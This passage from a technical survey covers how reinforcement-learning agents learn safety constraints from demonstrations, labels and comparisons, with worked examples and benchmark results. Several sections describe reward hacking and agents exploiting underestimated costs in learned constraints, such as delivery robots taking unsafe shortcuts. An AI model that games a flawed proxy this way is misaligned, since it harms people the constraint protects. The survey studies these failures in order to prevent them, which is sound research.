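Even with the correct reward, several constraints may fit the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single expert path that is consistent with three different forbidden regions. A common approach is to choose the smallest constraint that explains the expert's detour, but that constraint may not be safe. Banning the first plank of the lower bridge is enough to explain why the expert never crosses it, but an agent that later starts from the far bank could walk onto the bridge from the other end and meet the lion. Similarly, Scobee and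 Sastry's algorithm left part of the obstacle unmarked because the squares it had already marked made people unlikely to reach the rest.

A demonstration can still reveal a harm that nobody specified, which a failure flag can't do. If a vase stands on the shortest route and the expert walks around it, the learner sees that the detour reduced the expert's reward and infers a prohibition. If the vase stands in a corner where the expert had no reason to go, the learner either misses the prohibition or forbids the corner along with everywhere else the expert did not visit. If the state includes the robot's position but not the vase, the learner forbids the place where the vase stood, and the robot may break the vase once someone moves it.

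### Constraints and penalties

Kim and colleagues' game involves a policy, a cost function c and a Lagrange multiplier λ. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier is often unnecessary. If the designer's class of cost functions contains every positive multiple of each member, it also contains λc, so the learner can search for λc directly. If the functions are also linear in a fixed set of features, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The learner finds a penalty that, when subtracted from the known reward, explains the expert's behavior. On standard benchmarks, this simpler method performed about as well as or better than an established method with a multiplier.

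The learned penalty is the right size only for the demonstrated task, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows when applied to the two bridges. The lower bridge earns 10 and the upper bridge earns 9. The learner explains the expert's choice of the upper bridge with a penalty of 1.5 on the lower one, which reduces its value to 8.5. If the upper bridge later becomes slower and earns only 8, an agent with the fixed penalty crosses the lower bridge, while an agent that treats the lower bridge as forbidden doesn't. Hugessen and colleagues accept this point and recommend using the learned function as a constraint on the new task, with a new multiplier to rescale it.

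Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that sometimes no single penalty can explain two experts in the same environment. Suppose a delivery robot may take a noisy shortcut on at most half of its trips. The shortcut is worth 1 more than the long way for ordinary deliveries and 2 more for urgent ones, so the expert at each kind of delivery takes it exactly half the time. An agent with only a penalty will mix the two routes only if they are equally good, which requires a penalty of 1 for ordinary deliveries and 2 for urgent ones. Even then, it would do just as well by taking the shortcut every time, which breaks the rule. Kim and colleagues' algorithm can handle the different penalty sizes because it has a separate multiplier for each task.

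### A guarantee without known rewards

Lindner and colleagues' own algorithm, CoCoRL, does not require information about what the experts wanted. It summarizes each expert's policy as a list of average totals, one for each feature of the environment. For a delivery robot, the features might be seconds spent speeding and seconds spent close to people. CoCoRL assumes that each true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and an unknown limit.

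If two policies respect such a limit, any mixture of them does too, because the mixture's cost lies between theirs. So a policy is safe if its totals lie within the convex hull of the experts' totals, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. CoCoRL turns the sides of this region into linear constraints, then runs a standard constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm with those constraints and the new task's reward.

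Suppose that one expert averages 4 seconds of speeding and 0 seconds near people, another averages 0 and 6, and a third averages 0 for both. A policy that averages 1 second of speeding and 3 near people lies inside the triangle formed by the three experts, so it must be safe. A policy that averages 3 seconds of each lies outside the triangle. It would be safe if the true limits were 5 seconds of speeding and 7 near people, but unsafe if three times the speeding plus twice the time near people could not exceed 12. All three experts satisfy both versions, so the demonstrations don't determine which is true, and the learner has to reject the policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without more information, no set of policies larger than the one spanned by the experts is ever certain to be safe.

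CoCoRL's safety guarantee holds even if the experts are bad at their tasks, as long as they are safe. If they are also close to optimal, and their goals vary in the same way as the later tasks, the reward CoCoRL loses approaches zero as the number of experts grows. The guarantee covers only average cost. It also assumes the averages are known exactly, and when they are estimated from a finite number of recorded runs, a policy may exceed the limits slightly.

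In simulated grids, CoCoRL's policies were safe in every setting. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning produced unsafe policies, including one that knew the experts' rewards. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at an intersection, and then it had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. It also stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues replaced the defensive drivers around it with aggressive ones. But when it couldn't find a policy within the safe region, the car stood still before the intersection, which the results count as safe.

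Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays what experts have done and may perform very badly on a new task. This seems too strong for the driving test, where CoCoRL drove straight on after seeing only demonstrations of turns and did much better than an algorithm that chose among the experts' policies. The objection is fairer if the features are the visits to each state–action pair, because these are so detailed that CoCoRL can do little more than mix the demonstrations.

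Somebody has to choose the short list of features. In the driving simulator, the list included crashing and leaving the road, so the designers had already named the main harms, and CoCoRL had to learn only the weights and limits. This also makes transfer easier than with Qadri and colleagues' tubes, because the crash feature means the same thing whatever the car's brakes. However, if the delivery robot's list omits vases, two policies can have identical feature totals while one breaks a vase on every trip. The proof then no longer applies, because the true cost isn't a weighted sum of the listed features.

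### Inventing the unsafe examples

When the game between policy and cost function is played on a real robot, the robot has to run policies that break the true constraint until the learner has found it. Some methods use recorded data instead, but the data include runs by policies that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method, CF-KKT, that needs only safe demonstrations and the reward function. CF-KKT is model-based because it first learns from the demonstrations how the robot responds to its controls.

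CF-KKT takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions, and uses the learned model to predict where the robot would have gone. It then adds up the predicted reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and compares the total with the one predicted for the expert's actions. If the changed version has a higher total, CF-KKT treats it as unsafe and trains a neural network to assign it a positive cost. A second part of the training keeps the demonstrated states within the constraint and uses conditions that any optimal expert must satisfy at its edge.

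The proof is by contradiction. If the changed version broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it, continued safely and earned more reward, so the demonstration would not have been optimal. A version that scores higher must therefore break the constraint at some step, provided the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. The proof doesn't identify the step, and CF-KKT raises the average cost of the whole stretch, so it may also penalize some safe states.

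In the ideal version of this rule, future reward is minus infinity if no safe continuation exists. A stretch that ends inside the tube can then never score higher than the expert, so the rule would identify actual violations instead of the tube. In practice, CF-KKT estimates future reward from the expert's runs, which contain no failures. It may therefore overestimate the future reward of a stretch that ends in the tube and label it unsafe.

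On five simulated robots, agents that used CF-KKT's constraint spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than agents that used an earlier method, which had four times as much additional data from possibly unsafe policies. One four-legged robot still broke its constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a known reward and on a model that may be unreliable away from the demonstrations. It also relies heavily on the expert being optimal. Suppose a driver starts braking gently 3 m from the wall for comfort, but the reward counts only time. Braking at 2 m would be faster, and safe for a robot that can stop in 1 m, but CF-KKT would label it unsafe because it scores higher than the demonstration.

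## Theory: optimizing a policy against an imperfect learned constraint

An agent with a learned constraint looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those the constraint allows. If the constraint mistakenly allows a dangerous policy that earns more reward than the safe ones, the agent is likely to choose it. A constraint can therefore be accurate for nearly all the behavior in its training data and still fail once an agent optimizes a policy against it.

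### Small errors on the data, large errors elsewhere

Write C(π) for the true expected total cost of a policy π, and Ĉ(π) for the total according to the learned constraint. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever policy the agent adopts. If the agent accepts only policies with Ĉ(π) ≤ d, then

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + ε ≤ d + ε,

so it exceeds the limit by at most ε. A designer who knows ε can lower the limit to d − ε and prevent the violation entirely. The agent may then reject some safe policies, but only those with a true cost above d − 2ε.

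The requirement is hard to meet because it must hold for whatever policy the agent adopts. The learned cost has to be accurate in every state the agent might reach, but training only makes the error small on average over the data collected. Errors also add up over a run. If the learned cost of each step is within 0.05 of the truth and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted totals can differ by as much as 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5.

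Suppose a delivery robot collected its data on quiet streets, where it was close to people on 1 step in 1,000. Each such step has a true cost of 1, but the learned function assigns it 0, so the average error on the data is only 0.001 per step. The robot then finds that a shortcut through a crowd is faster and that the learned function assigns it no cost. If the robot is now close to people on 100 steps in 1,000, its average error is 0.1 per step, a hundred times larger, although the learned function has not changed.

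Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on this effect for rewards, and the main step of their proof works equally well for costs. Let the error be the true cost of a step minus its learned cost. Then

average error under π ≤ average error on the data + σ √χ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error on the data, and χ² measures how much π's behavior differs from the data. χ² is the average, over the steps π takes, of (frequency under π ÷ frequency in the data) − 1. For the delivery robot, σ is about 0.032 and χ² is about 9.8, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the error the robot makes. If π does anything that never occurs in the data, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

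### Ten unsafe policies

The agent's search causes trouble even when the errors average out to zero. Suppose the limit is 20 and ten policies each have a true cost of 25, so all ten are unsafe. The agent estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. An unsafe policy passes if its error is −5 or lower, which happens with probability 16%. The probability that at least one of the ten passes is

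1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 17.3, which is 7.7 below the true value, even though the individual estimates are unbiased. With a hundred such policies, at least one would almost certainly pass.

Assuming independent errors makes the example look worse than many real cases. Similar policies visit similar states, so a learned function's errors on them tend to be similar. If all ten errors were identical, the chance that any policy passed would stay at 16%. But training compares far more than ten policies, and it moves step by step towards higher reward and lower estimated cost, so it can reach policies whose cost is underestimated without relying on chance.

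More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this for a learned reward when the agent makes a single choice among four actions, whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. For some set of rewards and some way of sampling the comparisons, an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n greater than 1. An agent that assumes the worst plausible rewards does better. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound.

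The theorem shows that such a case exists, not that it is common, and it concerns rewards rather than constraints. A simulation in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows the same pattern: as the data grew, the error in the fitted reward fell, but the policy that maximized it got no closer to the best one. The paper attributes such failures to data that poorly cover the behavior of some policies. A constraint could fail for the same reason. If 999 of 1,000 labels concern one route and one unreliable label concerns the other, collecting 9,000 more labels on the first route reduces the average error but doesn't make the second route any safer.

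### Reward hacking when the proxy is a constraint

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected total under a proxy reward and J₂(π) its total under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

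In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also act at random, the pair is hackable again, because cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is truly worth 1.

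Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, though they concede that their definition may be too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find the misranked policy.

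A constraint has a different job. It doesn't need to rank policies, only to put each one on the correct side of the limit. The dangerous mistake is a policy with

Ĉ(π) ≤ d < C(π).

A learned cost that is always half the true cost is unhackable by the definition above, but with a limit of 20 it allows policies with a true cost of 40. Costs fitted to people's preferences can fail in this way. A similar problem can arise during training. According to *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly, but a small error in a cost estimate can put it on the wrong side of the limit and push the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction.

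The impossibility result does not carry over to constraints, however. If the learned cost is never below the true cost in any state, every policy the agent accepts is safe, including random ones. For the braking robot, a constraint that starts 2 m from the wall is wrong but harmless. An imperfect constraint can therefore be safe if it errs only by overestimating the cost, whereas an imperfect reward mostly can't be safe. If the constraint underestimates the cost in some states, optimization tends to find those errors.

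### Why agents underestimate future cost

Even with a perfect cost function, agents can underestimate future cost. Gao and colleagues trace this error to how agents learn to predict that cost. When a policy is over its cost limit, training favors the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose four actions would each lead to a future cost of 10, and the predictions are 7, 9, 11 and 13. The predictions are right on average, but the agent picks the action with a prediction of 7. It then uses that 7 to predict the cost one step earlier, so the underestimate spreads to earlier states.

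To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method, with the true cost averaged over 1,000 runs of the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost.

MICE corrects cost predictions using a memory of the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It adds an extra cost to each new state based on its similarity to the ten nearest states in memory. This extra cost rises when predicted costs fall below measured costs, drops when they exceed them, and fades as training continues. MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, partly so that the stored states stay relevant.

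Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds per method. Four tasks involved navigation and four involved running under a speed limit. They report that MICE committed far fewer violations than existing methods, at similar or higher reward, and none during training on the running tasks. They present the results as learning curves, without a table of totals.

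The extra cost has to be added in the right places. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the agents' reward, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Training two predictors and using the higher prediction reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. After each update, the policy's true cost is at most

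d − I + √(2φ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected total of the extra costs, φ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest average change in predicted cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions. An earlier bound for CPO is the same without I. With the experiments' settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 ε. Even if ε were only 0.1, the bound would allow a violation of 140 on a limit of 25, apart from the reduction by I. The experiments are therefore the better reason to think that MICE works.

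In these experiments, the environment provided the true cost of every step. MICE would be less useful with a learned cost function that assigns zero cost to some dangerous state, because that state would never enter the memory. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real cost signals may be noisy, and suggest storing states with a high predicted total cost instead. This would reduce the effect of random errors, but it wouldn't help with a harm that the cost function always misses.

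### What the remedies cost

A pessimistic agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate before comparing it with the limit. Wu and colleagues do this by training several networks to predict total cost and using

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

In the ten-policy example, adding one standard deviation effectively lowers the limit from 20 to 15, and adding two lowers it to 10. The last column below shows the downside for a safe policy with a true cost of 15.

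| Estimate must be at most | One unsafe policy passes | At least one of ten passes | The safe policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 82% | 84% |
| 15 | 2.3% | 21% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 16% |

The strictest rule rejects the safe policy 84% of the time, even when that policy is the best one available. But a pessimistic estimate has an advantage over a stricter limit, because its margin shrinks as the agent learns more. If further data reduced the standard deviation for the safe policy to 1, the policy would pass 99.9% of the time even with a margin of two standard deviations, while a limit of 10 would almost always reject it.

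In Wu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained without a margin committed many more violations and on two tasks never learned to stay within the limit, while too large a margin reduced reward. Their full method also stabilizes training, so that new data come from policies close to the current one. The networks' outputs then agree more closely, and the margin shrinks automatically.

They also tested the method on a real advertising platform, where the program bids for advertisers and should meet each one's target return. In the last two of four weeks, it missed the target for about 17% to 18% of advertisers, compared with 20% to 23% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them. Caution evidently did not require giving up revenue here, but many violations remained.

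*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of margin for agents that learn only from recorded data, and accepts that the margin leaves fewer policies to choose from. The problem is not solved, since *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) still lists biased estimates of total cost among the causes of violations in methods that reuse old data.

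Pessimism also assumes that the agent is uncertain where it is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes this for rewards, bounding the size of the error by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If the labels never mark a broken vase as a violation, the networks all predict that breaking one is allowed, so the standard deviation is close to zero and a larger k makes almost no difference.

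Another remedy is to collect new labels on the behavior of the chosen policy and retrain the constraint. In the ten-policy example, an unsafe policy that passed once would pass a second, independent estimate only 16% of the time. However, the agent can move on to the next candidate if one fails, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes both rounds is still about 23%. Requiring two passes also lowers the safe policy's chance of being accepted from 84% to 71%. Outside a simulator, the agent also has to run the unsafe policy to collect the new data.

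A retrained constraint may be accurate only near the policies it was trained with. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards that had worked for one agent could fail when reused to train a new agent from scratch. This is a reason to be cautious about reusing a learned constraint on another robot.

The agent can also stay close to the behavior in the data, which keeps χ² small. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings with flawed rewards, including the traffic simulation in which Pan and colleagues' agent blocked the on-ramp. Without a penalty for departing from the original policy, optimization always ended with a lower true reward than that policy had earned. With the best penalty, the agent outperformed the original policy in all five settings. Its improvement was about 85% of that from training on the true reward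 in traffic and blood-sugar control, but only about 21% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the type and strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

Two other methods limit optimization. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that is sufficiently correlated with the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for stopping training before true performance starts to fall. Both methods give up some proxy reward, and both need an assumption about how much the proxy may differ from the true reward.

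### Hand-written constraints under the same pressure

A hand-written cost function has no estimation error in the sense used here, because nobody fitted it to data. But the agent still has to predict the total future cost, and it can underestimate that total just as it can with a learned function. Gao and colleagues observed this underestimation with cost functions that the benchmarks' designers had written.

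Optimization also exploits specification errors. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually have a typical behavior in mind and write a reward that suits it, and the same is probably true of constraints. The half-meter rule is correct for a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² and drives no faster than 1.4 m/s. A designer who had only seen the robot drive at 1 m/s would have no reason to doubt the rule. Training for speed then leads the robot to drive at 2 m/s, where the rule fails.

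Written and learned constraints do differ in their pattern of errors. A simple written rule usually makes the same mistake about many policies. If it omits vases, it will accept all of ten vase-breaking policies, while a rule with the correct stopping distance will accept none of ten policies that drive too close to the wall. A neural network may have many small, unrelated errors, which give the agent more chances to find one. A person can also check the stopping-distance rule at 2 m/s with a line of arithmetic, but has no comparable way to check a network in every state. But a single written rule gives no measure of its uncertainty, so its designer has to guess how large a safety margin it needs.

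## Simulation experiments that compare learned constraints with the true ones

An agent can respect a learned constraint perfectly and still violate the constraint its designer had in mind. To measure such violations, researchers usually use a simulator with a built-in cost function. They treat this function, called the oracle cost, as the true constraint and hide it from the learner. The learner receives only demonstrations with low oracle cost, or labels that depend on that cost. It fits a constraint to this data and trains a policy under that constraint. The researchers then run the policy and add up its oracle cost.

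Many of these experiments also train a policy directly on the oracle cost, usually with PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. This comparison helps because a poorly trained policy can violate even a correct constraint. Suppose the cost limit is 20, and a policy trained on the oracle cost ends at 21 while one trained on a learned constraint ends at 27. Most of the second policy's excess is then probably due to the learned constraint rather than the training.

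Many of the tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of robot simulations. In Goal, the robot has to drive to one target after another without touching obstacles. In Push, it has to push a box to the target, and in Button it has to press the right button and avoid the wrong ones. In Circle, it earns reward for circling a central area but must stay inside a boundary. In other tasks, a simulated walker runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. In nearly all tasks, the oracle cost is 1 for each step on which the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.

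### Learning from demonstrations

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues extended inverse constraint learning to robots with continuous positions and speeds. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, so it needs a finite list of candidates and a model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the action is allowed, and the learned cost is 1 − ζ.

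Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy learns to maximize reward while keeping its total learned cost close to zero. Updates to the network then raise ζ on steps from the expert's demonstrations and lower it on the policy's steps. If the policy behaves like the expert, the two changes cancel. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, which discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

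Retraining the policy is slow, so the algorithm updates the network several times for each new policy, using steps it has already recorded. It weights each step by ζ_new/ζ_old to correct for the step's age. If ζ for some action has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 since the policy last changed, a step with that action counts half as much, because an up-to-date policy would take that action less often.

Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or rewards. The method needs demonstrations that are free of violations, because training makes it more likely to treat anything the expert did as allowed.

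Liu, Luo and colleagues then built a benchmark to compare such methods on shared tasks. They also introduced VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

A more recent comparison is discouraging. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used demonstrations by a person, who steered the robot with a keyboard for 40 runs in each of four tasks and never incurred any cost. Their own algorithm, SafeQIL, does not learn an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, and the agent in effect learns from

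p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × log p.

In a familiar state, where p is close to 1, this is essentially the task reward. When p = 0.01, it is about −4.6 plus a hundredth of the task reward, so the agent has a strong reason to return to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one.

The table gives each method's average oracle cost, with its reward in brackets.

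| | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| SafeQIL | 34 (5.3) | 29 (27.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 57 (−0.6) |
| Method of Anwar and colleagues | 63 (23.2) | 178 (28.4) | 222 (0.3) | 203 (0.0) |
| VICRL | 63 (21.9) | 5 (26.3) | 35 (−14.1) | 56 (−9.1) |
| Imitation without task reward | 45 (7.2) | 34 (11.9) | 98 (0.1) | 88 (0.8) |
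| No constraint | 49 (27.5) | 392 (58.8) | 299 (19.5) | 245 (1.5) |

The results here for Anwar and colleagues' method use the best of its original settings. With settings taken from VICRL, the method had lower costs on all four tasks but a negative reward on Goal and Button.

No method came close to the person on Button or Push. The person incurred no cost and earned more reward than any algorithm that learned from the demonstrations. VICRL did well on Circle, where the constraint is a simple boundary. On Goal, with the settings in the table, VICRL and the method of Anwar and colleagues incurred more cost than an agent with no constraint. That comparison is slightly unfair to the two methods, because both build on PPO and the unconstrained agent in the table uses a different algorithm. Unconstrained PPO with matching settings had costs of 57 and 61, so the learned constraints probably did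 no harm on Goal, but they had no visible benefit.

Papadopoulos and Vouros did not train a policy on the oracle cost, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining cost comes from wrong constraints and how much from poor optimization. They also ran each method only three times. When they removed SafeQIL's limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost on Goal fell from 34 to 29, although it varied much more between runs. These results are only weak evidence that the limit makes the agent safer.

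Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, and nearly every method generally got worse. In theory, wider coverage by demonstrations should bring the learned constraint closer to the backward reachable tube. One explanation, which they suggest but didn't test, is that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, so the larger datasets contained different ways around the same obstacle. If they are right, the problem would be common in practice, because large collections of human demonstrations rarely come from one person in one sitting.

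### Labels on stretches of behavior

Labels have an advantage over demonstrations because they can be collected on the learner's own behavior, including its mistakes. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, an algorithm that learns the cost function from labels on stretches of a run. An evaluator watches the run and then marks each stretch as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The designer still has to supply the threshold.

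The difficulty is to work out which states made a stretch unsafe. The obvious method is to give each state a probability of being safe and multiply these probabilities over the stretch. Over 1,000 steps, however, even a probability of 0.99 per step multiplies out to about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead copies the label of a stretch to every state in it and trains a classifier on the individual states. With enough data, the classifier's estimate that a state is safe approaches

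(appearances in safe stretches) / (appearances in all stretches),

and the learned cost is 1 if this is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a delivery robot often bumps into people at a crossing, and a harmless corridor leads to the crossing. The corridor appears in 60 unsafe stretches and 40 safe ones, so the learned function gives it a cost of 1. If the labels are correct, the function can't mistake an unsafe state for a safe one, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe stretch. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is therefore also within the limit on the true cost, provided that the labels cover every state and the classifier fits them exactly. The learned constraint then errs only by overestimating cost, which can make the policy too cautious. This excess caution shrinks as the stretches get shorter and disappears when each contains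 a single step.

A script provided all the labels in the experiments by reading the oracle cost. In Goal, Push and three driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues used stretches of one step, because contact with small obstacles is brief and because an untrained driving policy is so unsafe that the script would label every longer stretch unsafe. The script therefore labeled each step by whether its oracle cost was zero, so the learner only had to copy the oracle cost from examples, and it did this well. On Goal, with a cost limit of 40, its policy had an average cost of 35 and a return (total reward) of 24.7, compared with 34 and 26.2 for the best policy trained directly on the oracle cost.

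In the other tasks, each stretch was an entire episode and the threshold was zero, which makes it much harder to identify the steps that caused a violation. In Circle, one robot violated the constraint on 1.9% of steps and had a return of 36, while the best policy trained on the oracle cost violated it on 0.4% of steps and had a return of 45. RLSF reached about 80% or more of the performance of the best oracle-cost policy in seven of 11 benchmark tasks. This comparison favors the oracle-cost policy, because Chirra and colleagues compared its best single run with RLSF's average over six runs.

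RLSF also reduces the number of labels needed. It sends a run to the evaluator only if the run contains enough states unlike any in the runs already labeled. As the policy settles, new states become rare and RLSF stops sending runs. With about 1,950 runs labeled, this rule produced better results than labeling 2,000 runs chosen either at random or because the classifier was least certain about them.

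In another test, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function using a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, then used it to train a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot did about as well as one trained on the oracle cost. On the Goal task, its cost was 37 and its return was 1.2, compared with 41 and 1.5. The cost function transferred because the labels marked unsafe states rather than states from which failure was inevitable, and because the researchers left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the function's inputs. The learned constraint therefore didn't include a stopping distance that could be wrong for the new robot, which had to learn for itself how to avoid the unsafe states.

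Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that experiments with people would be valuable.

### Accepting or rejecting a run

An evaluator may easily judge a whole run unacceptable but struggle to say which states are unsafe. Briefly leaving a lane to avoid a pothole may be good driving, but briefly leaving it at high speed on a clear road is not. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use this example in *TraCeS* to argue that neither the cost nor the threshold is easy to write down. Their algorithm learns without either, from verdicts on whole runs or on the first part of a run.

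The method treats a violation as permanent, so an unacceptable run cannot become acceptable again. A neural network reads the run step by step and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. For example, factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 1 give a probability of about 0.49, and most of the drop comes from the third step.

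The algorithm turns these factors into costs by taking

learned cost of a step = −log(factor).

The four steps have costs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.69 and 0. Taking negative logarithms turns products into sums, so any method for constrained Markov decision processes can use these costs. The designer chooses an acceptance rate, which sets the limit on the total learned cost. For a rate of 90%, the limit is −log(0.9), or about 0.105.

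This limit is stricter than the acceptance rate requires. Suppose 95 runs out of 100 have a predicted probability of 1 and the other five have 0.01. The average is 0.95, which meets the target, but the average learned cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. A policy that meets the limit always meets the target, according to the network's predictions.

Low and colleagues tested the algorithm eight times on each of 12 tasks. A program again produced the verdicts, rejecting a run once its oracle cost passed 25. The average oracle cost of the trained policies stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lag, which was trained on the oracle cost itself, exceeded 25 on five tasks, and another method with the same information exceeded it on one.

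A learned constraint can't be more accurate than the oracle cost, which is the standard of accuracy. The more likely explanation is the extra strictness, which gives the policy a margin that PPO-Lag lacks. Consistent with this, the learned constraint led to a lower reward than PPO-Lag on 11 of the 12 tasks.

In the longest tasks, the program gave a verdict every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps came with 50 verdicts. A person would only have to mark roughly when the run became unacceptable, rather than give all 50 separately. Depending on the task, the algorithm used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labeled runs, in addition to an existing dataset on which the network had already trained. It also stayed below the limit on all 12 tasks with only 1,000 labeled runs. When the program gave just one verdict at the end of each run, the policies exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, even with 5,000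 labeled runs.

Low and colleagues point out that the learned costs do not reconstruct the oracle cost. The oracle cost is the same for the first unsafe step and the twenty-sixth, whereas the learned cost tends to peak around the step on which the total passes 25, since that is when the verdict changes. This is a reasonable signal for keeping an agent within the limit, but it would be a poor guide to which actions are dangerous.

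A verdict also doesn't show how bad a rejected run was. If nine runs each have a cost of 10 and are accepted, and a tenth has a cost of 300 and is rejected, the policy has a 90% acceptance rate but an average cost of 39. The averages in the main experiments show no such case, but the verdicts alone would not prevent one.

### Comparing two runs

Comparisons promise some of the missing information, because an evaluator who has rejected two runs can still say which was worse. Li and colleagues combine comparisons with verdicts in a method called PbCRL. Its starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two runs have learned total costs Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂, the model gives the probability that the evaluator prefers run 1 as

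P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)).

If two runs have costs of 1 and 3, the evaluator should prefer the one with the lower cost 88% of the time. Training adjusts the cost function to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

The model handles a verdict as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit. This run has a learned cost of zero, so

P(run is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ)).

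A safe run should have a negative learned cost, and an unsafe run should have a positive one. The agent has to keep its average learned cost at or below zero.

#### Why the average comes out too low

The learned costs can understate how much worse one run is than another, because training barely increases a difference that is already big enough to predict the preference. If the learned costs of two runs differ by 5, the model predicts the right preference with a probability of 99.3%. Even if the worse run is truly 36 units worse, raising the learned difference to 36 would add less than one percentage point to that probability.

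One collision often leads to others, so real costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have much higher costs than the rest. If the learned function underestimates the costs of those runs, its estimate of the average cost will be too low.

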